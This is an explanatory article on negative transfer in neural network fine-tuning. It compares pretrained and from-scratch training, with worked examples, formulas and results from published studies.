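# Negative transfer in fine-tuning: when a pretrained model makes a new task harder to learn

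## Pretrained encoders, fine-tuning and the loss surface

Transfer learning reuses a neural network trained on one task as the starting point for another. It is routine in image recognition and language processing because learning the second task usually takes less time and data. Sometimes, however, the reused network performs worse on the second task than the same network trained from random weights, which researchers call negative transfer.

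Groups that want software to recognise disease in chest X-rays usually start with a network already trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of about a million pictures in 1,000 categories, and train it further on X-rays. Krones (2026), in *From pre-training to downstream performance*, compared this approach with training from random weights, using 75,312 X-rays labelled for 14 conditions. The score was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, averaged 0.803 from the photograph-trained weights and 0.751 from random weights. ViT-small, a small vision transformer, averaged 0.778 and 0.648 respectively. All runs lasted 30 epochs (passes through the training images), a short schedule that favours the pretrained network, so longer training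 might have closed part of the gap.

The photograph-trained network is the base model, sorting photographs is its source task, and reading X-rays is the target task. The encoder, which is nearly all of the network, turns an image into features, a list of numbers representing edges, textures, shapes and more abstract patterns. The head is the output layer that turns those features into an answer. A head with 1,000 outputs for photograph categories is useless for X-rays, so in *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) replaced it with a head of five outputs, one for each chest disease they wanted to detect.

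After that replacement, the engineer can either freeze the encoder or fine-tune it. A frozen encoder's weights stay fixed while only the head learns. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025) describes this arrangement for chest X-rays, with a single linear layer as the head. Freezing takes little compute and can work well. In *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026), a frozen encoder trained on natural images reached an AUC of 0.75 on chest X-rays, against 0.67 for the best encoder trained on X-rays. Fine-tuning continues to train all or most of the pretrained weights. Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods across seven X-ray collections in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*. A frozen encoder with 7 billion weights scored roughly 3 to 7 AUC points below the best fine-tuned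 networks, which had fewer than 90 million weights.

Neither comparison shows whether pretraining helped at all. Testing that requires training the same architecture on the target task from random weights, as Krones did. This is called training from scratch, and its result is the scratch baseline.

### The loss surface

Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the correct answers. If every possible setting of the weights is a location and the loss there is its height, the result is a landscape, the loss surface. Gradient descent works out which direction slopes downhill most steeply and takes a step that way:

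w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope and η for the learning rate, which scales each step. In practice each step estimates the slope from a small batch of examples, so the weights follow an irregular path.

A network with a single weight shows why the starting point matters. Let the loss be L(w) = (w² − 1)² + 0.3w + 0.4. This curve has two local minima, points where no small change of the weight lowers the loss. One is at about w = 0.96, with a loss of 0.69, and the other is at about w = −1.04, with a loss of 0.09. The second is also the global minimum, the point with the lowest loss overall. A ridge at about w = 0.08 separates the two. Gradient descent with small steps reaches the worse minimum if it starts to the right of the ridge and the better one if it starts to the left. Each side of the ridge is a basin, a region from which descent leads to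 the same minimum.

The learning rate can change this. Starting from w = 1.5, training with η = 0.01 moves slowly down into the nearer, worse valley. With η = 0.2, the first step lands at w = −0.06, beyond the ridge, and the run ends in the better valley. Whether a basin traps a network therefore depends on how the network is trained.

Real networks have millions of weights. ResNet50, for example, has about 23.6 million, and Raghu and colleagues trained it on as few as 5,000 retinal photographs. Such a network is overparameterised, meaning that it can fit its training data in many different ways. Its loss surface therefore has many global minima, and these are often connected in low-loss regions rather than isolated in separate pits. A basin is better understood as all the weight settings from which training leads to one such region. These solutions fit the training images equally well but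 can differ widely on new ones, so a fine-tuned network may reach the lowest possible training loss and still perform poorly on new images.

### Weight decay, augmentation and momentum

Three common training aids change where descent ends up, and later experiments on starting weights switch them on and off.

Weight decay, or L2 regularisation, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. With learning rate η and penalty strength λ, the update becomes w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w), so each step shrinks every weight slightly before subtracting the gradient term. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues, 2025) used a strength of 0.05 on retinal scans. At its highest learning rate, 0.001, each step shrinks every weight by 0.005%, which adds up over thousands of steps. In a reused network, weight decay gradually shrinks inherited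 weights that training on the target data does not maintain.

Data augmentation alters the training images at random while keeping their labels. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* lists a typical recipe: mirror half the images, rotate them by up to 90 degrees either way, vary brightness and contrast by up to 35%, and cut out random squares. With these alterations, a solution that depends on accidental details of particular images has a high loss, so some of the bad valleys in the loss surface disappear. Choosing the alterations takes judgement. Raghu and colleagues mirrored retinal photographs but not chest X-rays, where mirroring would move the heart to the wrong side.

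Momentum makes each step depend on earlier ones. The optimiser keeps a running total v ← βv + ∇L(w) and moves the weights by −ηv. At the common setting β = 0.9, which Raghu and colleagues used for chest X-rays, a constant gradient eventually produces steps ten times as long as they would be without momentum. The accumulated velocity can carry the weights across a shallow dip in the loss. Momentum is part of the optimiser rather than a regulariser, but it too can change which solution a run finds.

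In reinforcement learning, the training data do not come from a fixed collection. An agent, such as a program that plays a game, gathers its own data by acting. It follows a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps each situation to an action. Its actions earn rewards, and training adjusts the policy to earn more. A badly chosen starting policy therefore affects the data the agent learns from as well as where gradient descent begins.

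### The case for reuse

The usual argument for starting from a pretrained model is that training takes less time and needs less data from the new task. According to *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026), ImageNet weights are the common default for dental X-rays because dental datasets are small and a network's early layers detect generic edges and textures, which need no relearning.

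The time saved by pretraining is easy to observe. In *IViT* (2026), a transformer for skin images reached about 84% accuracy after five training steps from pretrained weights and about 57% from random ones. In *Evaluating SAM-based and Convolutional Architectures in Thin Retinal Vessel Segmentation* (2026), a pretrained network came within 5% of its best score by the first check on two of four datasets. Some of this speed comes from the scale of the pretrained weights rather than from reused features. Raghu and colleagues replaced the pretrained weights with random ones that had the same mean and variance in each layer. This destroyed every feature, but training still sped up considerably.

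The retinal experiments with ResNet50 give the clearest series of results on how much data pretraining saves. The scores are AUC, in percent, for detecting diabetic eye disease.

| Training images | Random start | Pretrained start | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.2 | 94.6 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 93.3 | 94.8 | 1.5 |
| 50,000 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 0.4 |
| 100,000 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 0.1 |
| about 250,000 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 0.3 |

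With 5,000 images, ResNet50 gained much more from pretraining than two convolutional networks about a third of its size, which gained only 0.1 and 0.3 points. When all three started from random weights, both smaller networks beat ResNet50. Raghu and colleagues concluded that pretraining was partly compensating for an architecture too large for the task.

More recent comparisons are more favourable to pretraining. Isztl and colleagues trained the same networks from pretrained weights and from scratch. On 24,000 retinal scans, a standard vision transformer scored 96.9% with pretraining and 88.0% without it. On a task with only 2,264 images, pretraining raised another transformer's score from 79.0% to 99.2%. Scarce data cannot fully explain the advantage, because the largest average gap, 18.4 points, was on one of two tasks with more than 114,000 images. Short training does not always explain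 it either. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) gave the randomly initialized networks a longer training schedule, and the pretrained ones were still more accurate by 3.4 and 2.7 points.

### Literal transfer and its failures

Earlier training can also do harm, which is one of the oldest findings in the field. Bozinovski (2020), in *Reminder of the First Paper on Transfer Learning in Neural Networks, 1976*, describes experiments from 1976 to 1978 in which a simple network learned letters drawn on a grid of 35 dots. An untrained network needed two lessons to tell A from B, but one that had already learned E and F needed eight. Earlier training helped in other cases. A network that had learned A, B and T needed three lessons to learn E, F and T, while an untrained one needed twelve. Bozinovski also proved that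 for any two different patterns, some sequence of lessons will always correct this kind of network, whatever it learned before, so earlier training could slow its learning but not make the task impossible.

Networks with hidden layers, which lie between input and output, offer no such guarantee. Pratt, Mostow and Kamm (1991), in *Direct Transfer of Learned Information Among Neural Networks*, moved weights from small speech-recognition networks into larger ones and cut training time by up to a factor of ten. But Pratt (1992), in *Discriminability-Based Transfer between Neural Networks*, discussed several studies of "literal transfer", which copies the final source weights unchanged as the starting weights for the target task. In those studies, the copied networks often did worse than randomly initialized ones.

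In Pratt's explanation, a hidden unit's incoming weights define a boundary through the space of inputs (a line, if there are two inputs), and the unit responds differently on either side. Training on the source task places these boundaries between the source classes. If the target data are distributed somewhat differently, some boundaries are still useful and others have to move. Pratt observed that boundaries that weren't useful for the target task often stayed where they were, and that the ones that stayed tended to have large weights.

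Large weights make a unit harder to change for two reasons. First, the position of its boundary depends on the ratio between its weights, but the size of an update doesn't scale with them, so the same update moves the boundary less when the weights are large. For example, a unit with one input, weight 10 and offset −5 has its boundary at 0.5, and adding 0.1 to the offset moves the boundary to 0.49. With weight 1 and offset −0.5, the boundary is also at 0.5, but the same change moves it to 0.4. Second, the update contains the factor y(1 − y), where y is the unit's output. Large weights push y towards 0 or 1, where this factor is close to zero. It is 0.25 at y = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at y = 0.99.

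Shrinking all the weights equally, an idea that the later method shrink-and-perturb combines with added noise, did not satisfy Pratt, because well-placed boundaries drift away once their weights are small. The remedy was to scale each boundary by its usefulness on the target data. Pratt borrowed a measure from decision trees:

IM = (1/N) (Σ xᵢⱼ log xᵢⱼ − Σ xᵢ. log xᵢ. − Σ x.ⱼ log x.ⱼ + N log N)

N is the number of examples, xᵢⱼ is the number of class j on side i of the boundary, and the terms with a dot are totals for a side or a class. For two equally common classes, with logarithms to base 2, a boundary scores 1 if it separates them perfectly and 0 if both sides contain an even mixture. Useful boundaries keep weights in proportion to their score. Boundaries that score below a cutoff stay in position but get weights no larger than 0.5, so that training can move them easily. If their old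 weights were very unequal in size, they get new random weights instead. The output layer starts with random weights.

In a toy problem where the target data were the source data shifted along one axis, the network took about 3,100 epochs to separate the classes with literal transfer, about 600 with random weights and 390 with rescaled weights. Pratt then ran each method 100 times on each of seven larger tasks, including vowel recognition across speakers and heart-disease diagnosis across countries. Literal transfer levelled off at significantly worse scores than random weights. Networks with rescaled weights learned faster than those with random weights on six tasks and equally fast on the seventh, but their final accuracy was no better.

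The toy network learned slowly but was not trapped in a local minimum, since it eventually separated the classes. On the larger tasks the damage lasted, and Pratt's measurements cannot show whether those networks were in a true local minimum or their boundaries were moving too slowly to undo it before training stopped.

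## What counts as negative transfer and how it is measured

Pratt could tell that literal transfer was harmful because the same networks scored better when they started from random weights. The transfer gain puts a number on this comparison with the scratch baseline:

transfer gain = scratch error − transferred error

A negative transfer gain means that transfer did harm. For error rates, the gain is the scratch score minus the transferred score, so if a network trained from scratch misclassifies 20% of new images and a fine-tuned one misclassifies 26%, the gain is −6 points. For scores where higher is better, such as accuracy, the gain is the transferred score minus the scratch score. Krones's X-ray results for ResNet50, for example, give a gain of +0.052.

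Both errors are measured on new data after both networks have finished training. Some researchers measure speed instead. *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026) defines transfer as a reduction in training time compared with training from scratch, and reports that pretraining on random pixels helped networks memorise random labels sooner. A base model can speed up training and still lead to a worse final result.

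### Learning with and without source data

Negative transfer can occur without a neural network. In *To Transfer or Not To Transfer* (2005), Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues tried to predict whether a person would accept a meeting invitation. They used naive Bayes, a simple classifier that estimates how often each feature occurs with each answer and treats the features as independent. Each of 21 people supplied between 99 and 400 labelled invitations. For each experiment, the researchers chose one person as the target, trained on 2 to 32 of that person's invitations and tested on another 100 of them. They used other people's invitations as source data.

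The transfer version built one classifier for the source and one for the target, starting from the assumption that matching parameters in the two had similar values. The data could loosen that assumption for any parameter. This approach beat a classifier trained on the target person alone when the two people behaved alike, but often did worse when they behaved differently. Both effects faded as the number of target examples grew. The harm came from misleading information in the source data, which a handful of target examples could not correct. A poor local minimum cannot explain it, because the method estimates its parameters by sampling, not gradient descent.

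Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, gave the comparison a formal statement. Let A be a learning algorithm, S the source data, T the target data and R the expected error on the target task. Negative transfer occurs when

R(A(S, T)) > R(A(∅, T))

where ∅ means that the algorithm receives no source data. The left side minus the right side is the "negative transfer gap". Its sign is the opposite of the transfer gain's: a gap of 6 points is a transfer gain of −6. The results below are all transfer gains.

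The definition uses the same algorithm A on both sides to avoid two problems. If it compared the best possible algorithm with source data to the best possible one without it, negative transfer could never occur, because an algorithm with source data can always ignore it. If it compared one particular algorithm to the best target-only algorithm, a mediocre method that ignored the source data would count as negative transfer, even though it had transferred nothing. A claim that one dataset transfers badly to another is therefore incomplete until it names the training method.

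Wang and colleagues tested this on pictures of 31 kinds of office object, with images from Amazon's website as the source and photographs from a digital camera as the target. To make the source less useful, they distorted each source image with a probability of 70% and, independently, gave it a random label with the same probability. They used DANN, an algorithm that trains a classifier on both collections while encouraging the encoder to produce features that don't show which collection an image came from.

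| Share of target training images with labels | Accuracy with source data (%) | Accuracy without source data (%) | Transfer gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3 | 4.1 | +17.2 |
| 10% | 49.6 | 50.8 | −1.2 |
| 30% | 70.2 | 79.1 | −8.9 |
| 50% | 70.6 | 89.4 | −18.8 |

DANN became more accurate as labels were added, but the target-only baseline improved faster. With no labels, the baseline was close to guessing, so even badly corrupted source data helped.

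This looks like the reverse of the meeting experiment, where more target data reduced the harm. Wang and colleagues explain that labelled target data strengthens the baseline, which makes negative transfer more likely, but also lets a suitable algorithm detect misleading source data. Hierarchical naive Bayes could loosen the ties between its two classifiers, but DANN gives every source image equal weight. When the researchers added a gate that gives less weight to source images unlike the target data, the gains at the same four label shares shrank but stayed positive, at +17.4, +7.5, +2.2 and +0.8. The choice of algorithm mattered just as much. In a comparison of eight existing methods on this pair of collections, with few labels and the same level of corruption, the gains ranged from +7.2 to −20.5.

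Even the target-only networks in these office experiments started from ImageNet weights, so the gains measure the effect of adding source data. Jiang, Shu and colleagues (2022) extended the definition to fine-tuning in *Transferability in Deep Learning*, using a model trained from scratch on the target data as the baseline.

### Baselines that stop too early

A baseline trained from scratch is informative only if it has been trained for long enough. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, trained networks to find objects in COCO, a set of about 118,000 everyday photographs. They scored each network by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the predicted boxes match the real objects. After 180,000 training steps, a detector built on ResNet50 scored 40.3 when it started from ImageNet weights and 36.8 when it started from random ones.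 After 540,000 steps, the scores were 41.1 and 41.3. The transfer gain fell from +3.5 to −0.2, so the apparent advantage in accuracy disappeared, though the final difference is too small to call harm.

The random network needed the extra steps to learn generic features that the pretrained one already had. It also needed suitable normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside a network at a workable scale. The usual kind computes its statistics from each batch of images and works badly when memory limits the batch to a few large images. A fine-tuned detector can reuse its statistics from pretraining instead, but a detector trained from scratch has none. He and colleagues used normalisation methods that work with small batches for both the pretrained and the random networks.

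Other experiments show how easily the baseline can be too weak. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018), randomly initialised networks generally needed higher learning rates and stronger weight decay than pretrained ones, and they always benefited from longer training, while fine-tuned networks did not. *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers* (2021) allowed for this by training pretrained detectors for up to 100 epochs and randomly initialised ones for up to 400, then reporting the best result for each. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) trained networks to approximate physics simulations. Across random initialisations, the errors of networks trained from scratch varied two to four times as widely as those of pretrained ones, so a single run from scratch could be a misleading baseline.

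Not every large gain from pretraining comes from a weak baseline. In *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026), speech-recognition models trained from random weights finished 60 to 77 points behind their pretrained counterparts. The randomly initialized models used an untuned learning rate, and better settings would have closed some of the gap, but 82 hours of recordings is very little for learning speech recognition from scratch.

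An undertrained baseline makes pretraining look better than it is and can hide negative transfer. Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, returned to COCO with a stronger network and trained every run until further training stopped helping. Starting from ImageNet weights raised AP by 0.3 with light data augmentation but lowered it by 1.0 with the strongest augmentation, a clearer case of negative transfer than He and colleagues had found. Fine-tuning was still 1.3 to 8 times faster than training from scratch across their experiments.

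### Failing to fit and failing to generalise

Transfer gain can be negative for two reasons. In an optimisation failure, the training loss stays high or falls too slowly, so the network never fits its training examples well. In a generalisation failure, the network fits its training examples but does worse than the scratch network on new ones. Researchers can usually tell the two apart from the training error, but not from the test error alone.

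The table below uses invented data for one base model and four target tasks. Errors are in percent, with training error before the slash and test error after it.

| Target task | Scratch | Frozen encoder | Fine-tuned | Transfer gain from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0 / 20 | 18 / 24 | 0 / 14 | +6 |
| X-rays | 0 / 20 | 3 / 28 | 0 / 26 | −6 |
| Sketches | 0 / 20 | 30 / 33 | 25 / 29 | −9 |
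| Satellite images | 15 / 27 | 18 / 24 | 0 / 22 | +5 |

On flowers, the frozen encoder has a transfer gain of −4, but fine-tuning the same weights gives +6. The head cannot fit even the training images from the frozen features, so the encoder probably lacks something the task needs, which fine-tuning supplies. The negative transfer comes from freezing the base model, which is a good starting point for this task.

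On X-rays, the fine-tuned network classifies every training image correctly but does worse on new images than a network trained from scratch. It may well have reached a global minimum of the training loss that generalises less well than the scratch solution, so calling this a poor local minimum would be misleading.

On sketches, the fine-tuned network gets a quarter of its training images wrong. A network trained from scratch gets none wrong, so the architecture can fit them and the problem is optimisation. The fine-tuned network's test error is only 4 points above its training error, which also rules out overfitting as the main problem. The next step is to check whether the training loss is still falling, in which case longer training may help. If the loss is flat, the network may be in a local minimum or on a plateau with tiny gradients, and the final errors aren't enough to tell which.

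The scratch network in the satellite result has not finished learning its training data, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of pretraining. If more training lowered the scratch network's test error to 20%, the gain from pretraining would change from +5 to −2.

Both kinds of failure occurred in experiments with BERT, a language model. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, repeatedly fine-tuned it on small tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. Some runs ended no better than a rule that always gives the most common answer. Their training loss stayed near 0.69, the loss from giving each of two answers a probability of one half, and the gradients in the lower layers were close to zero. Taking smaller early steps and training for 20 epochs instead of 3 raised average accuracy on that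 task from 50.9% to 67.3%, which is consistent with an optimisation problem. Among the runs that did learn, networks with nearly the same training loss differed noticeably in accuracy on new examples, which is a difference in generalisation. The experiments did not compare these results with a model trained from scratch, so they do not establish negative transfer.

Networks trained from scratch can also fail to generalise. When He and colleagues cut COCO to 1,000 images, the detector trained from scratch eventually matched the pretrained one's training loss but scored only 3.5 AP against 9.9. Tuning its training settings separately raised its score to 5.4. Pretraining still gave a large gain, which came from better generalisation.

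### Forgetting, lost plasticity and overfitting

Catastrophic forgetting is a loss of performance on the old task, while negative transfer concerns the new one. A network can lose the ability to classify ImageNet photographs and become excellent at reading X-rays. To reduce forgetting, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends mixing some of the old data into fine-tuning, but this need not improve performance on the new task.

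The failed BERT runs are a hard case because the models did not learn the new task and also became much worse at BERT's original task, predicting missing words in Wikipedia text. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the failed optimisation had caused the forgetting, rather than the reverse. In their account, large gradients reached only the top layers, which changed a great deal without learning anything useful. When they restored the pretrained weights one layer at a time from the top, putting back about 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to recover the old ability. Successful runs had also forgotten something in the same layers, though much less.

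Negative transfer can be specific to a pair of tasks, whereas loss of plasticity is a general decline in a network's ability to learn after earlier training. In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks in turn: sweeping an object into a hole, pushing one past a wall and closing a window. The arm learned the pushing and window tasks almost perfectly when trained from scratch. After the sweeping task, it completely failed to learn pushing, but it then did far better on the window task. Loss of plasticity could explain the failure but not the recovery, so Ahn and colleagues attribute the failure to what the network had learned from sweeping.

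Overfitting means that a network fits its training data much better than new data. Any network can overfit, including one trained from scratch, so overfitting counts as negative transfer only when the reused model ends up worse than a well-trained baseline. He and colleagues cut COCO to 35,000 images, and their pretrained detector overfitted when trained with the settings chosen for the full collection. Comparing that run with a carefully tuned detector trained from scratch would have suggested negative transfer. Instead, they searched for better settings for the pretrained detector, including more variation in image size, and it reached 36.3 AP. The detector trained from scratch with the same new settings also reached 36.3 AP. The transfer gain was zero, and the original overfitting was due to the choice of settings.

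Poor training settings may also explain some of the failures in broad surveys such as *EMG-FM-Bench* (2026), which used a shared training procedure and found that pretrained models for muscle signals beat the same models trained from scratch in only 106 of 171 comparisons.

### Weaker uses of the term

Researchers sometimes use "negative transfer" to describe a model that does worse than another pretrained model. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) uses the term when an extra stage of training on synthetic data makes an already pretrained network perform worse. This comparison helps in choosing a training recipe, but it does not show that the network would have done better without any pretraining.

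Zoph and colleagues compared two checkpoints of the same architecture by their average precision (AP) on COCO, using the strongest augmentation. One checkpoint had 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet. The other had also learned from 300 million unlabelled images and reached 86.9%.

| Share of COCO used | Scratch | 84.5% checkpoint | 86.9% checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30.7 | 33.3 | 35.9 |
| 50% | 39.6 | 38.8 | 39.9 |
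| 100% | 44.3 | 43.3 | 43.8 |

With a fifth of the data, the 84.5% checkpoint did 2.6 points worse than the 86.9% checkpoint but 2.6 points better than training from scratch, so it was the worse base model but did not show negative transfer. With all the data, the 86.9% checkpoint was still the better of the two, but both did worse than training from scratch. An engineer who compared only the checkpoints would have chosen the 86.9% one without finding out that training from scratch worked better.

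In another weak sense, transfer is negative if the fine-tuned model does worse on the target task than the base model did before fine-tuning. This comparison is possible only if the base model can already attempt the task, as a speech recogniser can with a new set of recordings. Suppose the recogniser gets 10% of the words wrong before fine-tuning and 15% wrong after, while a model trained from scratch gets 75% wrong. Fine-tuning has made the recogniser worse, and the engineer should keep the original, but the transfer gain is still +60 points because it is measured against the model trained from scratch.

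### Losses hidden in an average

A positive gain can conceal harm to particular examples. Meftah, Semmar and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Supervised Domain Adaptation by Augmenting Pre-trained Models with Random Units*, trained a network to label the words in news articles and then fine-tuned it on social media posts. For each word they compared the fine-tuned network's answer with that of a network trained only on the posts. They split the gain into two parts:

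gain = share of words corrected − share of words spoiled

Fine-tuning corrects a word when the network trained from scratch got it wrong and the fine-tuned network got it right, and spoils a word in the reverse case. The researchers call the share of spoiled words "hidden negative transfer". On a task that divides tweets into phrases, fine-tuning corrected about 4.7% of the 2,242 words and symbols in the validation set (roughly 105) and spoiled about 1.7% (roughly 38), for a net gain of about 3 percentage points.

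The same task follows the pattern of the invented flower example. In a later comparison on the test set, the scratch network was 85.96% accurate, the frozen encoder 81.49% and the fine-tuned network 88.86%. Freezing the news features caused negative transfer in the strict sense. Fine-tuning them instead raised accuracy above the scratch network's, but still made some individual answers wrong.

Part of the 1.7% is probably ordinary disagreement, since two scratch networks with different random seeds would also differ on some words. But many of the errors Meftah and colleagues list across their tagging tasks match conventions of news writing. In the middle of a news sentence, a capital letter usually marks a name, and the fine-tuned networks labelled "Award", "Charity" and "Night" as proper nouns when they were common nouns. They also labelled the "'s" in phrases like "How's it going" as a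 possessive.

The researchers traced one of these habits to a single unit. Before fine-tuning, it responded to names such as "George" and "Washington". During fine-tuning, it responded to capitalised words in general, including "Man" and "Father". Most units behaved much as before. *Deep transfer learning for image classification* (Plested and Gedeon, 2022) describes the same tendency in image networks, whose pretrained weights usually stay close to their old values, especially when the target dataset is small. As a result, both useful and unsuitable features survive fine-tuning.

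## Frozen encoders that lack the features a task needs

When Meftah and colleagues froze the features their network had learned from news articles, it labelled tweets less accurately than a network trained from scratch. A frozen encoder with a linear head and a standard loss fails like this when even the best possible head gives poor answers. The cause cannot be a bad local minimum, because training such a head has none.

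This is because the loss is convex, which means that between any two settings of the head's weights, it never rises above a straight line joining its values at those settings. A linear head multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and the usual losses (squared error, or cross-entropy for classification) are convex functions of such sums. If a better head exists, moving a short distance towards it lowers the loss, so the current head can't be a local minimum. Gradient descent can still be slow, and the guarantee no longer holds if the head has hidden layers.

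Convexity does not help if the features omit information the task needs. An encoder that discards colour produces the same features for a ripe tomato and an unripe one of the same shape, so any head gives both the same answer.

### A model with an exact solution

Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025), in *Features are fate*, calculated how much a frozen encoder can cost. They used a deep linear network, which has several layers of weights but no nonlinear units between them:

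f(x) = xᵀW₁W₂…Wₖ

Each input x is a list of d random numbers. The matrices multiply out to a single list of d weights, so the network can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, however many layers it has. The layers still affect which features it learns during training.

The source labels are s·x plus noise and the target labels are t·x plus noise, where s and t are unit vectors. The angle θ between s and t measures how different the tasks are, from identical at 0° to having nothing in common at 90°. The source task has unlimited data, while the target task has n examples whose label noise has standard deviation σ. The error is the average squared difference between the network's output and the noiseless target t·x, so a network that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

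Pretraining starts from weights close to zero and ends with a network that computes s·x exactly. By then, every hidden feature is a multiple of s·x. This happens because, when gradient descent takes very small steps, the difference WᵢᵀWᵢ − Wᵢ₊₁Wᵢ₊₁ᵀ between neighbouring layers Wᵢ and Wᵢ₊₁ stays constant throughout training. It starts near zero because the weights do, so the two products remain almost equal. The last layer has only one column, so its product contains only one direction. The layer before it must therefore also end up with one direction, and the same argument applies back to the first layer. Once the network has learned the source task, the direction that remains is s.

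A head on this frozen encoder can do no more than multiply s·x by some number b. Its error is then

|t − bs|² = 1 − 2b cos θ + b²

The error is a parabola in b, with a single minimum of sin²θ at b = cos θ. Gradient descent finds this minimum easily. The remaining error comes from the part of t at right angles to s, which no value of b can fit.

With a limited number of examples, the head also has to estimate b from noisy data. The part of the target that it cannot represent acts as extra noise with variance sin²θ. Averaged over random training sets, the result is

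frozen error = sin²θ + (σ² + sin²θ)/(n − 2)

The second term shrinks quickly as n grows, because the head has only one number to estimate.

A network trained from scratch on the target task can learn any direction, but it has d numbers to estimate. Its error depends on γ = n/d, the number of examples per input dimension. For large n and d,

scratch error = (1 − γ) + γσ²/(1 − γ) if γ < 1

scratch error = σ²/(γ − 1) if γ > 1

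When there are fewer examples than dimensions (γ < 1), the network learns on average only a share γ of the target, measured by squared length, and misses the remaining 1 − γ. The other term is the error from fitting noise, which is the only error left once γ exceeds 1.

The table below covers tasks 60° apart with σ = 0.2. It gives the frozen encoder's error in the large-n limit. With 50 examples, the exact error is about 0.02 higher.

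| γ | Examples if d = 500 | Frozen error | Scratch error | Transfer gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | +0.15 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 0.75 | 0.54 | −0.21 |
| 0.98 | 490 | 0.75 | 1.98 | +1.23 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.04 | −0.71 |

With 50 examples, the frozen encoder is the better choice because one partly relevant feature predicts better than 500 badly estimated weights. As examples are added, its error stays at 0.75 while the scratch network's falls, and freezing begins to hurt at about 132 examples. If the labels had no noise, the crossover would come at γ = cos²θ, which is 0.25 here, because the scratch network could then learn as much of the target from the data as the frozen feature covers.

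### Regularising the scratch network and the head

The large gain at 490 examples comes mostly from the scratch network's high error there, not from the quality of the pretrained feature. When n is close to d, the scratch network can only just fit every label, including the noise, and it needs very large weights to do so. Its error rises sharply and then falls again as n grows, a pattern known as double descent. For these tasks, the frozen encoder appears to help between about 473 and 527 examples.

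Tahir and colleagues call this "anomalous positive transfer", because it occurs even at θ = 90°, where the pretrained feature is useless. When they repeated the simulation with weight decay for the network trained from scratch, choosing the best of five strengths, the spike disappeared. A weak baseline had made pretraining look better than it was, as with the detectors trained for too few steps on COCO.

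It might seem that regularisation would rescue the frozen encoder too. Ridge regularisation is weight decay applied to the head, with strength λ. With plenty of target data, it shrinks b from cos θ to cos θ/(1 + λ), and the error becomes

1 − cos²θ (1 + 2λ)/(1 + λ)²

At 60° the error is 0.75 with no penalty and 0.81 with λ = 1, and it rises with λ at every angle below 90°. Ridge regularisation is useful when a model has many poorly determined weights, as the scratch network does near γ = 1. But pretraining has left the frozen encoder with only one direction, and a penalty on the head can only weaken it. Fine-tuning can change the encoder's features, and it follows a different formula in this model.

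### Nonlinear networks and real images

Real encoders are nonlinear and keep more than one feature. Tahir and colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment with ReLU units, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The target function was an average of 100 such units, and the source function was the same but lacked some of those units. They pretrained a network with 1,000 hidden units on the source function, froze those hidden units, and trained a new head on the target.

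The pretrained features closely matched those of the source function, so the head could fit little of what a missing unit contributed to the target. The more units the researchers had removed, the larger the part of the target that no head could represent. They had no formula for the scratch network's error, so they measured it and found that it fell in proportion to n^−1.18, which means that doubling the data more than halved it. They predicted that freezing would start to hurt where this curve crossed the frozen network's minimum error. The prediction matched the simulations well for large target datasets and less well for small ones, where it left out the error in estimating the head. The test covers only shallow networks and artificial data, but it shows that the crossover does not require a linear network.

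The loss of features also depends on how the base model was trained. In a further experiment, the source function lacked 90% of the target's units. During pretraining, the researchers penalised weights for moving away from their random starting values, which preserved more of the hidden units' original variety. With the best of five penalty strengths, the frozen network avoided negative transfer, while a network pretrained without the penalty transferred poorly at nearly every dataset size. The researchers chose the strength by its error on the target task, so the result is a best case. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise reports that, for some tasks, an intermediate amount of feature learning generalises better than either extreme.

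A similar crossover occurs with satellite images of ice. *Cryo-Bench* (Kaushik, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 pretrained encoders with a U-Net (a convolutional network that labels every pixel) trained from scratch. The six tasks included outlining glacial lakes and classifying sea ice, and were scored by the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 100 is perfect. With all the labels, the U-Net averaged 69.31 and the best frozen encoder 67.86. With a tenth of the labels, five frozen encoders beat the U-Net. Four encoders also beat it after fine-tuning on all the labels with a learning rate chosen for each model, which suggests that freezing had limited their scores.

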